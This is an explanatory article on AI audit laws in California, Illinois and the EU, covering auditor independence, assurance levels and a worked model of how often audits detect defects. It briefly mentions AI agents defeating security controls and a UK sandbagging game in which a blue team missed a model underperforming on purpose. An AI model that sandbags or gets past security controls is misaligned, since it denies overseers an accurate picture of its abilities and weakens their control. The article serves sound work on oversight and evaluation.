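California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills about auditors on 9 September 2026. Under the first, AB 1405, only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 2029. The second, SB 813, defines such an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). It also lets the state designate *independent verification organisations*, which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, but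 explicitly does not require developers to hire one or undergo an audit.

A California State Assembly analysis shows that the definition in an earlier draft of SB 813 also covered an assessment of the AI system itself against an "advanced safety standard". The final law dropped this, although a designated organisation may still offer system audits.

To keep auditors independent, earlier versions of the bill would have barred them from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The final version forbids them to seek or accept such a job only while they are working on the audit. According to Mondaq, an audit firm also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit.

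Two other requirements could help someone later measure how often audits miss defects. According to Mondaq, auditors must describe each audit's limitations in their report and keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Reviewers could use the old files to re-examine past audits, as cancer programmes review old mammograms.

Under SB 813, applicants for designation must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use, but they do not have to show how well those methods work. The state could also ask for results from a trial with planted defects when it writes the application requirements.

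Newsom sped up this work on 18 September. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describes the new laws as a response to "inaction by Congress" and to incidents in which AI agents defeated security controls. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026), the state must now publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than SB 813 required, and complete key work on the register by 1 December 2027.

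The order also asked state agencies to recommend stronger requirements by 16 November 2026. One proposal, described in TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*, would place a verification organisation inside each frontier company's laboratories for regular "audits and evaluations". Another would have outsiders verify the safety documents that companies already file. The first could lead to audits of the AI systems themselves, but the order does not require either proposal.

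According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, a Virginia commission is still studying how to license AI auditors, and legislators may consider a bill in early 2027. The coalition campaigns for such laws.

### Europe's platform audits and the voluntary commitments

Among these rules, Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act has the longest record. It requires very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Auditors check whether the company meets its duties under the Act and its commitments under codes of conduct. They examine an AI system only where it affects whether the company meets these obligations, for example when it recommends posts or removes illegal ones.

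The access and independence rules are stricter than those in Illinois. The platform must give auditors access to all relevant data and premises and answer their questions. A firm cannot audit a platform if it sold the platform other services on the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and it cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

A supplementary EU regulation requires auditors to reach "reasonable" assurance, which is high but not absolute. It also requires them to consider *detection risk*, the risk that they miss something that matters to their conclusion, which is close to a miss rate. But the regulation sets no maximum for this risk and does not require auditors to measure it with planted faults.

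In the United States, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

Anthropic promised on 12 September to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Embedded evaluators could test a new model before release instead of waiting up to a year. But a team that works beside the developers every day may come to share their assumptions, and if it is the only outside team, the defects it misses may go unnoticed.

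The table compares the rules that have legal force.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 and SB 813 | EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Yearly from 2028 | No audit required | At least yearly |
| Scope | Framework for catastrophic risks, and internal controls | Controls needed to comply with state law | Duties under the Act and codes of conduct |
| Access | Materials reasonably necessary; developer may forbid notes and copies | Agreed with the client | All relevant data and premises |
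| Independence | No financial interest; fee may not depend on result | No interest likely to impair objectivity; no review of own work | Limits on other services; ten-year limit; fee may not depend on result |
| Trigger for an extra audit | None | None | None, though major new features require a new risk assessment |
| Required detection rate | None | None | None; auditors assess detection risk themselves |

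### The four AI Assurance Levels

A law could specify how thorough an audit must be without giving a detection rate. Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* for this purpose. Each higher level gives auditors more time and access and makes it harder for the company to deceive them.

| Level | Time | Main access | Resistance to deception | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor | $300,000 to $600,000 |
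| 2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of training and test logs, decision records, staff interviews | Can find carelessness and selective reporting, but assumes no active deception | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Can find most concealment | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Can find even fairly small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year |

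At level 1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous abilities and interview key staff. At level 2, they also check that the model they are testing is the one customers use, and they repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations. Level 3 requires someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. Level 4 uses several teams with no shared dependencies and is meant to satisfy even rival governments that distrust each other.

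Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they judged that level 2 would be feasible by the middle of that year. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if investment started soon.

None of the levels has a detection rate. Brundage and colleagues describe a conclusion at level 3 as "highly likely to be true", but this does not specify what share of defects the auditors would find. A level 1 audit might conclude, for example, that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a system could reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. If the chance that the system had this ability was 20% beforehand, it is about 14% after the report if p, the chance that the evaluation would detect the ability, is 0.35, and 2% if p is 0.9, but a reader who knows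 only the level cannot tell which is closer.

A higher access level should raise p, but perhaps not for every defect. In the UK sandbagging game, the blue team missed a sandbagger despite having access to the models' internal activity. Even full access helps little if no known method can reveal the defect.

The Illinois audit does not match any one level exactly, because the auditor may see the kind of internal documents that level 2 requires but does not have to run even the basic system tests of level 1.

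### A worked design with three kinds of defect

An invented example shows what a regulator would have to know to estimate a regime's detection rate. Suppose half of the serious defects in a type of system are easy to find, with p = 0.9 for each audit. Another 40% are hard, with p = 0.35, and the remaining 10% are invisible to the auditors' method. Misses are independent for each defect, and every defect is present throughout. Then

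share found after n audits = 0.5 × (1 − 0.1^n) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.65^n) + 0.1 × 0

| Audits | Easy defects found | Hard defects found | Invisible defects found | All defects found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 35% | 0% | 59% |
| 2 | 99% | 58% | 0% | 73% |
| 4 | Over 99.9% | 82% | 0% | 83% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 99% | 0% | 89% |
| 4, two of them by another method | Over 99.9% | 82% | 51% | 88% |

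The first method never finds more than 90% of defects, however many times the audit is repeated. A designer who knew only that one audit finds 59% would expect four to find 97%, since 0.41^4 is less than 3%. A fifth audit would add 2.5 percentage points, because the method cannot detect more than half of the defects that remain after four.

The last row replaces two of the four audits with a method that has p = 0.3 for the invisible defects and does as well as the first method on the others. A method that finds only 30% of each kind would still raise the total from 83% to 87%, although a single audit with it would find about half as many defects as one with the first method. But if the new method can find only the invisible defects, the total falls to 78%, because only two audits can then find the hard ones.

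These results depend on the assumed mix of defects, which nobody has measured for real AI systems. If 30% of defects were invisible, 40% easy and 30% hard, four audits by the first method would find 65%, and no number of audits could find more than 70%.

The schedule matters as much as the number of audits. If every defect had a six-month detection window, yearly audits would find about 30% of them in time and quarterly audits 73%.

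### What each rule would have to specify

Estimating how often the Illinois audits find hidden defects would start with a list of the defects that count. The Act's threshold for catastrophic risk specifies a level of severity but not a type of defect. Detection rates would need to be measured separately for a model that helps a user attack a power grid and a company that did not run a test it had promised. To measure the first rate, the state would have to require tests of the deployed system. To measure the second, it could plant errors in copies of a company's records and count how many the auditors find.

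Illinois would also have to decide how similar successive audits may be. The Act sets the interval at one year, but four yearly audits could all use the same method, or two of them could use a different one. In the worked design, the detection rate is 83% in the first case and 88% in the second. A rule requiring an audit for each major release would then determine how many audits could find each defect.

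California is deciding who may audit AI systems, but it does not yet require an audit with a set scope and interval, which is also needed to estimate how often audits find hidden defects. Before then, the state could still test auditors by requiring applicants for designation to examine a common set of systems, some with planted defects and some without. The results would show the applicants' detection and false-alarm rates. If the state kept the results for each defect and not just the totals, it could also see which auditors miss the same defects.

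The Commission could set a maximum detection risk for the most important duties covered by the European audits. Auditors would then have to show that their tests meet it, for example by adding known illegal posts to a copy of a platform's moderation system. Under the 29-trial rule, they would need to add 29 different posts and find all of them to show that their tests catch at least 90% of such posts.

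No one can estimate what audits under the White House accord and the companies' pledges could detect until both have binding terms. Those terms would specify which systems outsiders may test, which tests they may run, how soon after a change they may run them, and who receives the findings. A federal law, such as the proposed FRONTIER Act, would need the same terms.

Audit rules do not have to fix the detection rate, p, in advance. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. A legal minimum detection rate of 90% could lead auditors to choose planted defects that are easy to find, or to flag nearly everything. A regulator could first require auditors to publish their detection and false-alarm rates for each type of defect, then set a minimum once several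 years of results exist.

### The case for a yearly audit with a low detection rate

Supporters of yearly audits can accept that one audit misses many defects, because a company has a reason to keep its promises if it knows an outsider will compare them with its records. The prospect of an audit deters deliberate shortcuts but doesn't prevent faults that nobody has noticed.

The Illinois fines add little to this pressure. According to Latham & Watkins, the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can seek these fines. A developer that expected to earn an extra $5 million by skipping a promised test and releasing a model a week earlier would still come out $4 million ahead, even if it were certain to be caught and fined $1 million. Publishing a redacted audit report probably adds more pressure, because customers,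 investors and opposing lawyers can read it.

Audits also leave evidence that regulators can use later. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that governments may lock in rules that do not work if they act too early, but leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. It proposes letting companies design their own safety practices, requiring them to disclose the evidence, and giving public bodies the means to check it.

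Illinois could roughly estimate the share of defects that audits miss, because the same state agency will receive both redacted audit reports and reports of critical safety incidents. After an incident, the agency could check whether the cause was present at the last audit and whether the auditor had looked for it. Outsiders could not easily do this, because the agency's yearly report will contain only anonymised totals. The count would be small, and it would give only a minimum miss rate because it would leave out defects that had not yet surfaced.

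Preparing for an audit can improve a company's controls even if the auditor finds nothing. Staff have to keep test results, record why a manager overruled a warning, and write down who may stop a release. But a company may improve its paperwork without changing its practices, so auditors need to follow a few real decisions from start to finish.

### Too few auditors, high costs and false assurance

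Business groups doubt that there are enough good auditors. According to Citizen Portal's account of a committee hearing, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 premature because the field lacks objective standards for judging auditors. She expected that without such standards, the bill's register of auditors would lead to audits of uneven quality and breed distrust. A 2025 California State Senate analysis argues the opposite, that a register identifies capable auditors and sets rules for them before any later law makes audits mandatory.

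Bennett's objection is a good reason to test auditors before relying on them, but a weaker reason not to have a register, since poor auditors can already sell their services without one. The timing still matters, because if audits become compulsory before anyone has tested the auditors, companies will have little except price to compare them on. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit" (MLex, 2026).

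A shortage of auditors could also cause more audits to miss the same defects. If three firms audit every large developer with the same testing tools, a defect those tools miss can go undetected across the industry. Brundage and colleagues suggest accrediting auditors and letting a lead auditor hire specialists in fields such as security or biology. Accreditation should allow different methods, since a single approved method would recreate the ceiling in the worked design.

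Cost is less of an obstacle for the companies that Illinois covers. A company at the $500 million revenue threshold would spend about 0.1% of its revenue on one level 1 audit, and between 0.24% and 0.48% on four a year. For about $1.2 million, it could buy four of the cheapest level 1 audits or one level 2 audit. Nobody knows which option would find more defects, because nobody has measured p for either level.

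For a small firm that uses an invoice agent, an audit at these prices could cost far more than the duplicate payments. The firm could instead rely on an audit that the agent's supplier commissions for all its customers, and add a cheap check of its own bank records.

The most serious concern is that a passed audit will make people trust a system that nobody has properly tested. SB 813 makes an audit under an identified standard relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. A developer could therefore cite a clean compliance audit even if no auditor looked for the fault that caused the harm. The law limits this a little by requiring the state to publish a notice that its criteria do not endorse any AI system.

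The Transparency Coalition replies by comparing AI auditors with accountants, who risk their reputation whenever they sign a company's accounts. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. But Arthur Andersen was a large and respected firm, and investors relied on its yearly audits of Enron. A missed defect harms an auditor's reputation only after it comes to light, and a defect in an AI system may surface long after the auditor has moved on, or may never be traced to the audit.

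A more direct remedy is to state on the front page of each report what the auditor could have found. For the invoice agent, it might read: "We checked whether the supplier followed its testing policy. We did not test the agent. This audit could not have found a fault in how the agent handles idle jobs." A court or a customer could then see that passing the audit is little evidence that the agent avoids double payments.
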